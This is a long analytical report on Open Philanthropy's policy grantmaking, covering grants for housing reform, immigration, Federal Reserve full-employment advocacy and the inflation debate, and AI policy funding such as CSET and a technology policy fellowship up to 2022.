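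Seattle, where Sightline had promoted the grand bargain, completed 12,730 homes in the first ten months of 2024, more than in any full year of the previous two decades. Nobody has worked out how many of those homes were built because of the new rules, let alone because of the grants.

Critics of housing reform have a case even if it works. Effective Altruism Concepts objects that the gains go mostly to fairly well-off people in rich countries, which is close to Open Philanthropy's reason for leaving criminal justice. It adds that some building rules improve the quality of housing and infrastructure. Many tenant groups fear that redevelopment will push out residents of cheap older buildings. Coefficient Giving answers that several recent studies found new homes, even expensive ones, tend to make housing more affordable for poorer households too.

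### Immigration: a larger prize and fewer openings

Migrants to rich countries earn so much more because better equipment, infrastructure and institutions make their labour more productive. Karnofsky thought this gain was far larger than the effect of any direct aid his team knew of. The estimates he cited, near 50% of world GDP, are so high because they assume that a large part of the world's workforce could move. They also assume that rich countries would stay as productive as before. No grant could bring that about, so the estimate, like Hsieh and Moretti's figure for housing, shows the size of the problem but is little guide to what a campaign could win.

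Washington's many immigration campaigners argued mostly about undocumented immigrants already in the country in 2014. Good Ventures reported finding very few organisations dedicated to letting more people, including lower-skill workers, come to rich countries. The grants Open Philanthropy listed under immigration policy total about $14.8 million.

| Recipient or purpose | Total, $ million |
|---|---|
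| Center for Global Development and the economist Michael Clemens: research and policy proposals | 4.4 |
| International Refugee Assistance Project | 3.8 |
| Seasonal work in the United States for Haitians | 1.9 |
| Mercy Corps: trials of seasonal migration in Africa | 1.7 |
| Labor Mobility Partnerships, a new organisation | 1.2 |
| Niskanen Center | 1.0 |
| ImmigrationWorks | 0.4 |
| Other | 0.4 |

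In July 2014, Good Ventures gave $285,000 to ImmigrationWorks, which organised small business owners to ask for more visas for lower-skill workers. In GiveWell's *ImmigrationWorks grant* (2014), the staff admitted that they had no strong sense of what the money would achieve, but they wanted to learn about the field and strengthen one of its main groups. Good Ventures gave the group another $150,000 in October 2015, according to its *ImmigrationWorks Foundation — General Support*.

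In 2015 Open Philanthropy gave $360,000 over two years to the Niskanen Center, a new libertarian think tank that planned to supply arguments and policy ideas to influential people in Washington. Open Philanthropy was unsure that this would work but saw "an unusual level of alignment" with its own aims. By 2018 Niskanen was spending about $1 million a year on immigration. Open Philanthropy then gave it another $400,000 to keep relationships and ideas ready for a better moment, although it expected no significant progress in federal policy for several years. It ended its support two years later, and Good Ventures' *Niskanen Center — Research on Immigration Policy (2020)* records a final grant of $200,000.

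The Haiti project tried to help Haitians work in the United States without a new law from Congress. American farms could already hire seasonal workers from abroad on H-2A visas, so Open Philanthropy paid two organisations, the U.S. Association for International Migration and later Protect the People, to help Haitians use them. It hoped the scheme would eventually support itself. The project did not reach the scale it had hoped for, partly because new patterns of migration start slowly. Open Philanthropy published its lessons from the project in October 2017. The scheme still depended on the US administration, which three months later took Haiti off the list of countries whose citizens could get these visas.

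Open Philanthropy had assumed that other foundations already paid for most of the advocacy on refugee resettlement. It became more hopeful about this work when it found that they gave fairly little. As a result, it made several grants to the International Refugee Assistance Project, the last of which was a $1 million exit grant. In 2020 it continued to support the Center for Global Development, but planned to cut its funding from $600,000 a year to $200,000.

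Opponents of immigration reject the goal itself, arguing that lower-skill newcomers compete for work with the poorest Americans, strain public services and change communities faster than residents want. Some economists add that mass migration could damage the institutions that make rich countries productive, in which case the estimated gains of about 50% of world GDP are far too high. Karnofsky acknowledged the controversy in May 2014 and planned a thorough review of the arguments on both sides. He had not finished the review when he ranked labor mobility first among his longshots, and by then the funder was already supporting Clemens's work.

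People who favour more migration thought Open Philanthropy should have tried countries where the public was friendlier to their cause, because American politics was especially hostile to it. Open Philanthropy seems to have stayed mostly in the United States because learning another country's politics takes a lot of staff time.

### Why housing grew and immigration did not

Until 2021 the two programmes were about the same size, though immigration had received slightly more money. By March 2025 housing grants had reached almost $27 million. Berger and Reid then announced the Abundance and Growth Fund, which would spend at least $120 million over three years. Good Ventures committed $60 million, and other donors, including Patrick Collison, matched it.

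Housing will get only part of the Abundance and Growth Fund's money. The fund also took over Open Philanthropy's work on innovation policy, which had made more than $20 million in grants to speed up science and technology. It also covers energy, clinical trials and government capacity, according to Coefficient Giving's *Abundance and Growth*. Matt Clancy, who had led the innovation work, now runs the fund, according to Open Philanthropy's *Announcing the New Leader of Our Abundance and Growth Fund*. Housing grants have also gone abroad. Open Philanthropy's *YIMBY Melbourne — General Support* documents $500,000 for a group in Australia.

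Tractability is a better explanation for why housing pulled ahead than the size of the potential benefit or a shortage of like-minded groups. The staff rated land use as only moderately important and labor mobility as enormously so, and both causes had few like-minded groups. Visas are a federal matter, so one hostile Congress or president can block nearly everything. Housing campaigners could choose among dozens of states and thousands of cities and work wherever they found allies. The 2015 update had already noted that causes with many such "venues" offer a funder more ways to make a difference.

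The comparison is an imperfect test of tractability, though, because the immigration grants were so small. Niskanen and ImmigrationWorks together received about $1.4 million over six years, a quarter of what went to California YIMBY alone. Open Philanthropy kept those grants small because it expected little from them, but grants of that size were unlikely to prove it wrong. Outside events also helped housing in 2025. Other donors were willing to share the cost, and Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson were about to publish *Abundance*, which argued for building more of almost everything. Berger and Reid warned that political conditions can change quickly, as Open Philanthropy had found in other causes, and gave this as one reason for limiting the commitment to three years.

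Immigration funding later resumed in a narrower form. Good Ventures' *Fund for Global Talent Mobility — High-Skilled Immigration Grants* records $900,000 in October 2023 to help skilled people use existing visas, and Good Ventures' *Fund for Global Talent Mobility — High-Skilled Immigration Grants (2024)* records another $1.1 million a year later. Open Philanthropy classed both grants as innovation policy. They did not require new laws, but they were not aimed at the poor workers whose possible gains had drawn Karnofsky to the cause.

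## What did it fund on central banking and unemployment, and was the advice right?

Unlike housing campaigners, people who want to change US monetary policy have only one body to persuade, a committee in Washington at the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the country's central bank. According to Open Philanthropy's *Macroeconomic Stabilization Policy*, the funder made 40 grants worth more than $26 million to get policymakers to give unemployment more weight. It started with the Fed and later moved on to Europe.

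### How the Fed weighs jobs against prices

The law requires the Fed to pursue both maximum employment and stable prices. Its main tool is a short-term interest rate. When it lowers the rate, people and firms borrow and spend more, and employers hire more. If spending grows faster than output can, prices rise faster. The Fed aims for inflation of 2% a year. Economists call people who worry more about unemployment, and so prefer lower rates, "doves", and people who worry more about inflation "hawks".

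The trade-off does not last forever. If the Fed held unemployment very low for years, people would start to expect higher inflation and build it into wages and prices, and inflation would keep climbing. The lowest unemployment rate that avoids this is called the "non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment" (NAIRU). Nobody can observe it, and estimates of it vary, so economists with the same data often disagree about when to raise rates.

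Interest rates also cannot go far below zero. The Fed cut its rate almost to zero in the 2008 financial crisis, and the recovery was still slow. It had other options, such as buying bonds, promising to keep rates low until unemployment reached a stated level, or aiming for higher inflation. The Fed used some of these to some extent. Open Philanthropy's staff argued in *Center for Popular Democracy — Fed Up Campaign (2016)* that the Fed should have gone further, because inflation stayed below 2% and many people remained out of work. They suspected that it had held back partly because the public believed it was already doing all it could. If so, a public campaign could give the Fed room to do more in the next recession.

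### The case for looser policy

Alexander Berger led this work and drafted the fullest statement of the case, which Open Philanthropy (2015) published to explain a grant. He argued that a percentage point of unemployment hurts people more than a point of inflation. The evidence came mostly from surveys in which Europeans rated their life satisfaction. One study found that a point of unemployment lowered satisfaction 1.7 times as much as a point of inflation, and two later studies found a ratio of about four or five. Unemployment also holds down pay for people who keep their jobs. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that later became a grantee, estimated that each extra point reduced annual wages by almost 2% for the worst-paid tenth of men and by about 0.9% for the median worker.

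Under some prominent economic models, however, central banks should put 10 to 20 times more weight on stabilising inflation than on unemployment. Berger largely discounted these models because estimates of the cost of inflation varied widely and his team did not know the methods well.

The survey results alone do not settle the question, because the harm from higher inflation can last longer than the benefit of lower unemployment. Berger cited the conventional estimate that keeping unemployment one point below the NAIRU for a year raises inflation by half a point indefinitely. Even if a point of unemployment is five times as harmful as a point of inflation, ten years of that extra inflation would cancel out the gain. The case therefore depended on inflation being too low already, so that a small rise would do no harm. In early 2015 inflation was below the Fed's target, and surveys showed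 that people expected it to stay close to 2%.

Berger also thought raising rates too early was a worse mistake than raising them too late. The Fed can raise rates further if inflation appears, but it cannot cut them much once they are near zero. Investors saw about a 20% chance that rates would be back at zero within two years of the first increase.

He acknowledged that he "could fairly easily be wrong on the merits". Officials at the Fed knew more than he did, and many of them disagreed with him. He guessed that they were still reacting to the inflation of the 1970s, or were applying old models where those models no longer called for higher rates, but he was not confident about this. His colleagues had not checked every claim either, because the debates were too complex.

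### From new ideas to a campaign

In May 2014, Karnofsky planned to support research and new ideas rather than partisan fights. It was hard to say whether the field was crowded. Economists studied the field intensively and the Fed had a large research budget, but Karnofsky knew of no major foundation that had made it a top priority. He had noticed one gap in the work on "automatic stabilisers", such as benefits that rise automatically in a recession, which was working out the details so that both parties might accept them.

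Three months later Open Philanthropy gave $100,000 to the Center for Popular Democracy, a progressive organising group, for a campaign to press the Fed to keep rates low until the country reached full employment. The group had heard of Open Philanthropy's interest and asked for funding. The campaign, later named Fed Up, also wanted the public to have more say in choosing the presidents of the 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks, who take turns voting on interest rates. Directors elected by commercial banks help to choose these presidents, which Open Philanthropy's staff found hard to justify.

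Open Philanthropy called itself "unusually uncertain" about this first grant. The staff worried that their economics might be mistaken, and that a successful campaign could weaken the Fed's independence by encouraging every side to mobilise. But they expected the campaign to move policy slightly if at all, and only within the range Fed officials were already considering. They saw this limit as an advantage. They also thought most outside pressure on the Fed came from the financial industry and conservatives worried about inflation, so adding doves would restore some balance. They said they would have been much less sure of the grant if doves had already dominated the debate.

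In support of the January 2015 grant of $750,000, about three quarters of the campaign's budget, Berger also argued that a campaign is more likely to change policy if its position is correct. If the Fed listens to good arguments and ignores bad ones, advocacy will do more good than harm on average, even when the funder doesn't know which side is right. This assumes that officials can tell good advice from bad under public pressure, but the usual reason for making a central bank independent is to protect officials from that pressure.

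Open Philanthropy did not abandon research. In September 2014 it gave $335,000 to the Full Employment Project at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center on Budget and Policy Priorities — Full Employment Project (2014)*. It later paid for work on automatic stabilisers as well. But advocacy took most of the American money. By 2016 the programme had moved ahead of immigration and land use in staff attention, because, as Karnofsky (2016), in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, explained, its opportunities seemed "timely and high-potential". These are the largest totals, added up from individual grants:

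| Recipient | $ million |
|---|---|
| Dezernat Zukunft, a German think tank, partly to pass on to other European groups | 8.7 |
| Center for Popular Democracy and its lobbying arm: Fed Up | 6.3 |
| Employ America and its action fund | 5.8 |
| Economic Policy Institute, 2018 and 2020 | 1.3 |
| Washington Center for Equitable Growth | 0.9 |
| Center on Budget and Policy Priorities | 0.6 |

The Economic Policy Institute had also received a grant in June 2016, according to Longterm Wiki's *Economic Policy Institute — Macroeconomic Policy Research (2018)*. The institute studied how unemployment, wages, inflation and productivity affect one another.

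Employ America was a new organisation that made the public and intellectual case for full employment. Open Philanthropy's *Employ America — General Support (April 2019)* records $300,000 to launch it and pay for a six-month pilot. As with California YIMBY, Open Philanthropy helped create a group because it could not find an existing one. This time it already knew the founder, Sam Bell, who had worked as a consultant for both Open Philanthropy and Fed Up.

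When Open Philanthropy gave $100,000 to the Center for Popular Democracy's lobbying arm in 2018, it said that the stronger job market had made it "less confident" about what the Fed should do in the short term. It kept funding the Fed Up campaign because it thought the advocacy would be most useful in the next recession. At the end of 2015, its staff had already accepted the risk that Fed Up might one day demand lower interest rates than they thought were right.

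### What the grantees changed

Fed Up quickly won attention and meetings. In 2015 it brought roughly 100 people to the Fed's annual gathering at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, where President Obama's chief economic adviser spoke at the campaign's event. Its representatives met the presidents of 10 of the 12 regional Fed banks. Open Philanthropy thought it "very likely" that the campaign was responsible for the Fed's new Community Advisory Council, a panel that would meet the Fed twice a year. Its reasons were the timing, the wording of the announcement and that no one else had been asking for such a panel.

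The staff claimed much less about interest rates. They doubted that the campaign had meaningfully shifted any official's views, and did not think it had greatly affected the choice of new presidents in Dallas, Philadelphia and Minneapolis. In December 2015 the Fed raised rates for the first time since the crisis, against the campaign's advice. The *Washington Post*'s editorial board accused the protesters of endangering the Fed's independence. Open Philanthropy called its next grant, which eventually came to $1.4 million, "unusually risky" because it might provoke hawks into organising better.

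In August 2020 the Fed moved towards the doves. It adopted "flexible average inflation targeting", which meant letting inflation run moderately above 2% for a time if it had long been below 2%. It also said it would respond when employment fell short of its maximum level, so low unemployment alone would no longer be a reason to raise rates. The Hoover Institution's *Former Fed Vice Chair Richard Clarida Talks Pandemic Monetary Policy and Inflation* (2024) credits Clarida with leading the change.

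Berger later said that the Fed and Congress had become more concerned with employment and that Open Philanthropy "might've played a small role". He considered this a big win because the stakes were so high. There is no good way to tell how small the role was. The Fed had other strong reasons to change course, since inflation had stayed mostly below 2% while unemployment fell to 3.5%, lower than most forecasters had thought possible without faster inflation. Open Philanthropy had planned to evaluate Fed Up in more detail when the next recession came, and had considered searching the transcripts of the Fed's 2016 meetings for signs that conversations with workers had influenced officials. In its summary of the closed programme, Open Philanthropy cites the coronavirus recession as evidence that strong policy works, but does not estimate what its grantees contributed.

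### The 2010s and the inflation of 2021

The 2015 advice looks good in hindsight. Unemployment was close to 6% when Berger wrote, and by the end of 2019 it had fallen by more than two points without causing the inflation that hawks feared. The economy evidently had more room to grow than many experts believed. But the Fed raised rates repeatedly between 2015 and 2018 and employment grew anyway, so we can't tell from this exactly what lower rates would have achieved.

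When the pandemic struck in 2020, the Fed cut rates to near zero and bought bonds on a huge scale, and Congress sent out trillions of dollars. The American economy grew 5.7% in 2021, its fastest rate since 1984. Inflation had passed 7% by early 2022 and peaked at about 9% that June.

*Critique of OpenPhil's macroeconomic policy advocacy*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the funder shared responsibility for this. The essay accepts that looser policy may well have been right in the 2010s and early in the pandemic. It criticizes the money Open Philanthropy gave in 2021, when further stimulus was adding few jobs and a lot of inflation. It paraphrases the economist Jason Furman, a former Obama adviser, as saying that the first $1 trillion of stimulus produced a great recovery and the last $500 billion produced mostly higher prices. Prices rose faster than average pay.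 The essay also warns that voters might turn to populists, and that rising American interest rates would pull capital out of poor countries, which Open Philanthropy cared about most.

People disagree about whether anyone should have seen this coming. In February 2021 one economist calculated that the planned stimulus was about three times as large as the gap it was meant to fill, and by May the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers was warning of inflation. But private forecasters surveyed that month put the chance of inflation above 4% that year at only 0.5%. In June most economists in another survey were unsure whether policy posed a serious risk of prolonged inflation, but when asked again in November, most agreed that it did.

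The dates weaken the essay's causal argument. Congress passed the last large stimulus, the American Rescue Plan, in March 2021, and the essay places the disputed grants in the middle of that year, so they cannot have caused the law. At most, they helped keep interest rates low for some months longer. If Open Philanthropy contributed to the inflation, it did so mainly through the earlier grants that helped make the dovish view respectable, and the essay does not try to evaluate those grants.

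The Fed's new framework may have mattered more than any 2021 grant. In September 2020 the Fed promised to keep rates near zero until employment had recovered and inflation was on track to exceed 2% for some time. It did not raise them until March 2022, when inflation was already near 8%. Broken supply chains and the war in Ukraine also pushed up prices, and Europe had severe inflation after a smaller stimulus.

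According to the essay, the advocacy either worked and contributed to the inflation, or had no effect and was not a big win. It could also have helped in 2020 and made little difference in 2021. But to fairly take credit for a more dovish Fed, Open Philanthropy would have to accept some of the blame for how that Fed behaved when prices rose.

Peter Favaloro, who had taken over the programme, replied that a dovish approach has drawbacks as well as benefits. He argued that policymakers will always err in one direction at some point in the business cycle, and that a funder can reasonably prefer too much inflation in booms to too much unemployment in slumps. The essay's author agreed that this trade-off usually holds, but thought policy in 2021 had gone far beyond it. Later events partly supported both views. Inflation fell to about 3% by mid-2023 while unemployment stayed below 4%, so the overshoot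 did not end in the mass unemployment that doves most wanted to avoid, but households had already paid the higher prices.

In August 2025 the Fed dropped its policy of making up for low inflation with a period of higher inflation, and removed its language about employment shortfalls. Its chair, Jerome Powell, said the idea of a deliberate, moderate overshoot had proved irrelevant, because the inflation that arrived was neither deliberate nor moderate. The revised framework keeps part of the doves' case, since it still accepts that employment can sometimes exceed estimates of its maximum without endangering stable prices. While the Fed was still reviewing the old framework, Employ America's *ICYMI* had already called it "ill-suited" to shocks that threaten jobs and prices together, and had added preventing shortages to the group's aims.

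### Why the funder stopped, and what it had been sure of

Open Philanthropy wound down its American grants after what Karnofsky and Berger called the country's "rapid recovery" (*Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, 2022). They did not cite inflation as a reason. Berger had already said that he did not plan to expand the programme because he expected to find better opportunities elsewhere (quoted in *Two tentative concerns*, a January 2022 forum post). Fed Up received a final $500,000, and Employ America received $1.25 million.

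Open Philanthropy continued its funding in Europe, where it saw a long record of high unemployment and very low inflation. It gave Dezernat Zukunft another $2.4 million in 2022, then a $2 million exit grant in May 2023 (Longterm Wiki, *Dezernat Zukunft — Exit Grant*). By then euro-area inflation had peaked above 10%, so the original argument that it was too low no longer applied.

Karnofsky later described the effort to the journalist Ezra Klein as a choice of values. He said Open Philanthropy had funded groups with their own expertise that cared about full employment, as anyone who valued everyone equally would. It had not studied macroeconomics itself and then told the Fed it was wrong. Readers of the 2022 essay objected that most hawks would also say they valued everyone equally. Hawks may believe that inflation does more damage, and an outsider cannot dismiss that belief as a difference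 in values without first judging the evidence. Berger had examined a good deal of evidence in 2015, more than Karnofsky's account suggests, and had concluded that he might be wrong. Open Philanthropy paid for the campaign even though economists disagreed about whether looser policy would help or harm people. The same kind of doubt later counted against advocacy on AI.

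## How far did Open Philanthropy stay out of AI policy before 2023?

Karnofsky's 2014 list of American policy causes did not include AI. His team was studying AI separately, as one of the global catastrophic risks, and had not found a clearly important policy change for any of those risks except climate change. Karnofsky thought this might change. Until then, the team would learn how to fund policy work by doing it on other causes, to be ready "if and when it becomes important to do so".

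Open Philanthropy's work on prisons, housing, immigration and the economy was therefore partly practice for AI policy. It is hard to tell how much it helped, because different people did the later work. Cockburn and Berger ran domestic programmes, while Luke Muehlhauser handled the largest AI policy grant. He had previously directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI.

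Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* said in 2015 that "advocating for regulation would be premature". It suggested that a donor could fund technical research, research on law, ethics, economics and policy, and related education. It did not rule out later advocacy, and it left open the question of whether policy research or advocacy could make people less likely to weaponize AI.

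Open Philanthropy spent heavily on AI policy. By the end of 2022, it had committed about $100 million to a single Washington think tank, helped place people in the Senate and federal agencies, and supported an organisation that ran AI seminars for members of Congress and their staff. But it rarely paid anyone to push for a specific law on AI.

### What the AI grants paid for

Muehlhauser listed the early grants in a footnote to *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a late-2020 Open Philanthropy post. He used "AI governance" to mean the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. He cared mainly about "transformative AI", software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

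The footnote lists 37 grants that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly for their effect on AI governance. Many of them also supported other work, so Muehlhauser guessed at the share of each that went to governance. He put it above 90% for 22 grants, below 35% for 11, and in between for the other four, which included a 2017 grant to the AI laboratory OpenAI.

The work started slowly. Only one of the five grants from 2015 and 2016 was almost entirely about governance, and it went to George Mason University for the economist Robin Hanson. Seventeen of the 37 grants date from 2020. Muehlhauser wrote that annual spending varied greatly with how much time the staff could spare and which opportunities came up.

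The table sorts the main grants on his list, together with later ones from 2021 and 2022, by the kind of work they supported.

| Kind of work | Main AI grants, 2015–2022 |
|---|---|
| Research | Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI); earlier grants for Allan Dafoe at Yale and Oxford; RAND; MIT; AI Impacts |
| Training and placing people | Technology Policy Fellowship ($2.9 million, including biosecurity); a policy fellowship at Georgetown University ($0.5 million); scholarships; career advice from 80,000 Hours |
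| Advice to officials | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, $101.9 million); Center for a New American Security (CNAS, $5.1 million in 2022, plus earlier grants); Wilson Center |
| Advocacy for a specific rule | None identified |

These categories overlap. CSET advised officials, but it also did research and trained people. Muehlhauser valued GovAI, a research centre then at Oxford University, both for its research and for bringing capable people into the field.

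The 2020 list includes one grant to RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American government. The grant funded a researcher named Lohn, who studied how to test AI systems. RAND's much larger AI grants, of $5.5 million and $10.5 million, came in 2023, according to Good Ventures.

Open Philanthropy gave the Wilson Center, a think tank in Washington, three grants between 2018 and 2020. The Center ran a seminar series on AI for congressional staff, executive branch officials and some members of Congress. Muehlhauser counted the series among the work he had found most helpful. Open Philanthropy's grants to CNAS, which specialises in defence, ranged from $24,350 for planning possible projects to $5.1 million in July 2022.

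Muehlhauser said that he funded both research and "advocacy" for nearer goals once he had come to believe that achieving them would help. His example was "high assurance", or strong confidence that an AI system will behave as intended. He wanted more work on ways to achieve this and wider awareness of how difficult it is. Open Philanthropy funded two papers on the subject in 2020, one by Lohn and one by Flournoy and colleagues. An official who found them convincing could ask for better testing without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

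Policy was also a minor part of Open Philanthropy's work on AI in some periods. Good Ventures lists about $29 million in grants on AI risk for the second half of 2022. About $5.4 million of that was clearly for policy, and almost all of that went to CNAS. Redwood Research, which does technical work on AI safety, received $10.7 million in the same months.

### CSET: a think tank close to the security agencies

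In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch CSET at Georgetown University. That March, Campus Technology's *Georgetown Announces AI-Focused Center* (2019) reported that the centre had joined Georgetown's School of Foreign Service and planned to use the university's contacts in security policy.

CSET was to study how new technologies affect national and international security, starting with AI. It would follow developments in the countries that American policymakers watched most closely, write reports and give briefings on practical policy options, and prepare its staff and students for important policy jobs. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* names the government and major news outlets as the main audiences for CSET's advice.

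Jason Matheny, its founding director, had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. He also sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. Before recommending the grant, Open Philanthropy's staff asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking about him, and concluded that these leaders respected him. The staff also believed he shared their interest in doing as much good as possible for the money.

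Five of the eight founding team members that Open Philanthropy described had held government posts. William Hannas was the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's Open Source Enterprise. Michael Sulmeyer directed plans for cyber policy in the office of the Secretary of Defense, and Jamie Baker was chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy, where she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI, and had then studied Chinese AI in Beijing.

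The staff expected governments to face more and more demands to act if AI kept improving quickly. They could not foresee the details, so they wanted officials to have good advisers when those demands came. This was worth paying for even if Congress was not considering a bill on AI.

Open Philanthropy still had a point of view when it made the grant. Its staff agreed with *Technology Roulette*, a report that former Navy secretary Richard Danzig wrote for CNAS. Danzig argued that people in national security worry too much about staying ahead in technology. Being ahead, he wrote, does not prevent accidents, or dangers that can't be found by examining any one part of a system, such as an arms race or a state striking first because it fears losing its weapons. Open Philanthropy had already paid for outreach about the report, and it hoped that funding CSET would lead officials to take these dangers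 seriously.

That is an attempt to change how a government thinks, and some people would call it advocacy. It differs from California YIMBY's work because neither Danzig's argument nor CSET's remit committed anyone to a particular rule. Open Philanthropy's staff listed among their concerns about the grant that CSET might draw regulators to AI too early, though the caution of CSET's leaders reassured them.

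Open Philanthropy's first grant to CSET was large by its own standards, at 110 times the size of its first grant to California YIMBY, which it had also helped to create. Staff explained that a new centre needs a long commitment, and that they did not expect to find as good an opportunity in AI policy for some time. But the grant came to about $11 million a year, less than half of what the criminal justice programme was spending.

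Open Philanthropy increased its funding for CSET before five years had passed. In January 2021 it recommended another $8 million, particularly for CSET's work on AI and security, according to Good Ventures. That August it recommended a further $38.9 million over three years. According to an article on CSET's website, the August grant was $42 million and would keep the centre running through 2025. Either figure brings the total to more than $100 million.

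### The Technology Policy Fellowship

CSET advised government officials from its base at a university. Open Philanthropy also helped people work inside government through its Technology Policy Fellowship. It told applicants in *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* that it wanted more people in American policy who shared its longtermist concerns, especially about AI and biosecurity. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority.

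Open Philanthropy chose the fellows, trained them, gave them mentors and helped each find a full-time post in or near Washington. In January 2022 it set aside $2.87 million for the first group of 15, or about $191,000 each. Some of this went to their host organisations and some to running the scheme.

Ten of the 15 fellows went to think tanks and similar non-profits, including the Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. One of them went to CSET, which Open Philanthropy had launched three years earlier. Three fellows joined federal agencies: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Pentagon's policy office and the health department. The other two worked in the Senate, according to Open Philanthropy, one for Senator Martin Heinrich and one for the Commerce Committee's subcommittee on space and science. Some of the fellows worked on biosecurity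 and had little to do with AI.

The two Senate posts came closest to lawmaking. Open Philanthropy told applicants that fellows in Congress would research technology policy, brief members, help prepare for hearings, build coalitions and draft legislation. A fellow could therefore help write a law on AI. Open Philanthropy picked the fellows and the broad subject, but fellows in Congress work for the member or committee that hosts them, and elected politicians decide which bills to pursue.

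Open Philanthropy paid for similar posts elsewhere on a smaller scale. It reports giving Georgetown University $246,564 in December 2021 for a fellowship on AI and cybersecurity policy, and another $239,061 a year later.

### AI beside the domestic programmes

Open Philanthropy's funding for CSET and the fellowships, plus its 2022 grant to CNAS, adds up to about $110 million. Including GovAI, the Wilson Center, RAND and many smaller recipients would raise the total. The next table compares this with the four domestic programmes and gives, for each, one official decision that a grantee tried to bring about. The criminal justice figure is Sempere's count.

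| Area | Total, $ million | A decision that a grantee sought |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice, 2013–2021 | 199.6 | A vote for the Reform L.A. Jails ballot measure |
| AI policy, to the end of 2022 | 110 or more | None identified |
| Housing, to March 2025 | almost 27 | Approval of Seattle's "grand bargain" on denser building |
| Macroeconomic policy | over 26 | Low interest rates until the country reached full employment |
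| Immigration | 14.8 | More visas for lower-skill workers |

Open Philanthropy did not stay out of AI policy, judging by the money it committed. By the end of 2022, it had committed more to AI policy than to housing, immigration and macroeconomic policy combined, even counting more than two extra years of housing grants. Of the five areas, only criminal justice received more.

CSET accounts for 92% of the $110 million. Without it, the identified sum is less than $9 million, which is below even the immigration total. If CSET is seen as a university research centre with good contacts, Open Philanthropy mostly kept its distance from AI policy. But CSET's own goals included briefing policymakers and preparing people for jobs among them, which better supports seeing it as a way to influence the American security agencies, and therefore as one of the largest policy bets that Open Philanthropy ever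 made.

The domestic programmes also differed from one another. Most of Cockburn's grant money went to groups that pressured officials from outside, and California YIMBY lobbied for particular state laws. The immigration programme looked more like AI. Less than a tenth of its money went to Niskanen and ImmigrationWorks, which argued in Washington for more open rules, and much of the rest paid for research and practical schemes. So Open Philanthropy could be fairly confident about which way policy should move and still hold back from campaigning if it saw little chance of winning.

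Open Philanthropy's approach to AI contrasts most clearly with its approach to housing and macroeconomic policy. It initially planned to fund research in those two areas, but was funding advocacy within months. It made no similar shift in AI for more than seven years after its 2015 write-up. Muehlhauser explained in 2020 that he often could not tell whether a given policy would do good or harm.

### Advice can also lead to a law

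Muehlhauser opened his 2020 post with a case in which research led to legislation within weeks. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the spread of nuclear weapons. Ash Carter and his colleagues wrote a report for the task force on what might happen to the Soviet arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, whose staff were already working on a similar idea.

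After the meeting Carter stayed behind with the senators' aides to draft a bill. Nunn later recalled that they built a Senate consensus within three or four weeks. The resulting programme paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, and by 2013 it had deactivated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads.

Muehlhauser used the story to show that governing a technology can do a lot of good. He added that he was not comparing AI to loose nuclear weapons or calling for strict arms control. The story also shows why a funder that hopes for laws might pay for advice. Carnegie and MacArthur supported experts whom senators trusted, without having to choose a bill in advance, and one of those experts helped write the law once a crisis had made it possible.

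CSET and the fellowship could work in the same way. If so, Open Philanthropy might eventually affect legislation more than its lack of campaign grants suggests. But advice of this kind works only if politicians already want to act or an expert can persuade them in a meeting. Nunn and Lugar were powerful, came from different parties and were looking for a plan. California's housing campaigners had to win over legislators who faced organised opposition, which they could not have done with briefings alone.

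### Grants that may be missing from the count

People who followed this funding disagreed about how much there was. *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, a 2022 forum post, criticised the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller effective-altruist fund that shared some staff with Open Philanthropy. In the comments, one reader doubted that longtermist funders had paid for much policy work. Another pointed to CSET and said they knew of at least $20 million more in policy projects, though not necessarily all from Open Philanthropy. The first reader conceded the point and admitted to not having looked into it much.

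Someone who worked for the fund added that funders publicize many policy grants less, because publicity usually harms policy work. Almost all applicants for policy money asked the fund not to publish a description of their project, and it often referred them to private donors.

This probably affects the count for Open Philanthropy mainly after late 2020. Muehlhauser wrote that his footnote covered every grant so far with a motive related to AI governance, so the list should be close to complete up to then. He made no such claim about 2021 and 2022. An unpublicised grant for AI lobbying in those two years would not be surprising, but a large programme of them would have been hard to hide. Open Philanthropy also did not generally keep lobbying grants secret, since it published its grant to California YIMBY and the reasons for it.

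The forum post is also some evidence that advocates were looking for money. Its author, who had received a policy grant from the fund in 2019, knew of three groups that wanted to start think tanks and one that wanted to run a mass campaign. The fund had turned down all four. A senior person at another effective-altruist organisation had told the author that funders rarely backed new longtermist policy projects, except perhaps when very senior and trusted people led them, as with CSET. That account is second-hand and concerns several funders, but it fits what Open Philanthropy did. It backed young campaign groups in housing, but its largest AI grant by far went to a former head of an intelligence research agency.

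Grant titles show the same pattern. Between July and December 2022, Good Ventures listed several grants with "advocacy" in their names, none of them about AI. They included $3.4 million to press for malaria funding and $10.3 million for campaigns on farm animals. In June 2023, Good Ventures listed $552,500 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, under the title "AI Safety Policy Advocacy".

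## Did anyone know which AI policies would help?

Muehlhauser held back from AI campaigns mainly because he could rarely tell which policies would make the world safer. In his late-2020 post for Open Philanthropy, he wrote about "intermediate goals", such as a particular regulation, that a funder pursues because it expects them to improve a final outcome. For him, that outcome was how transformative AI turns out. He had no concrete list of intermediate goals that would improve it, because his expectations about their long-run effects kept changing as he learned more.

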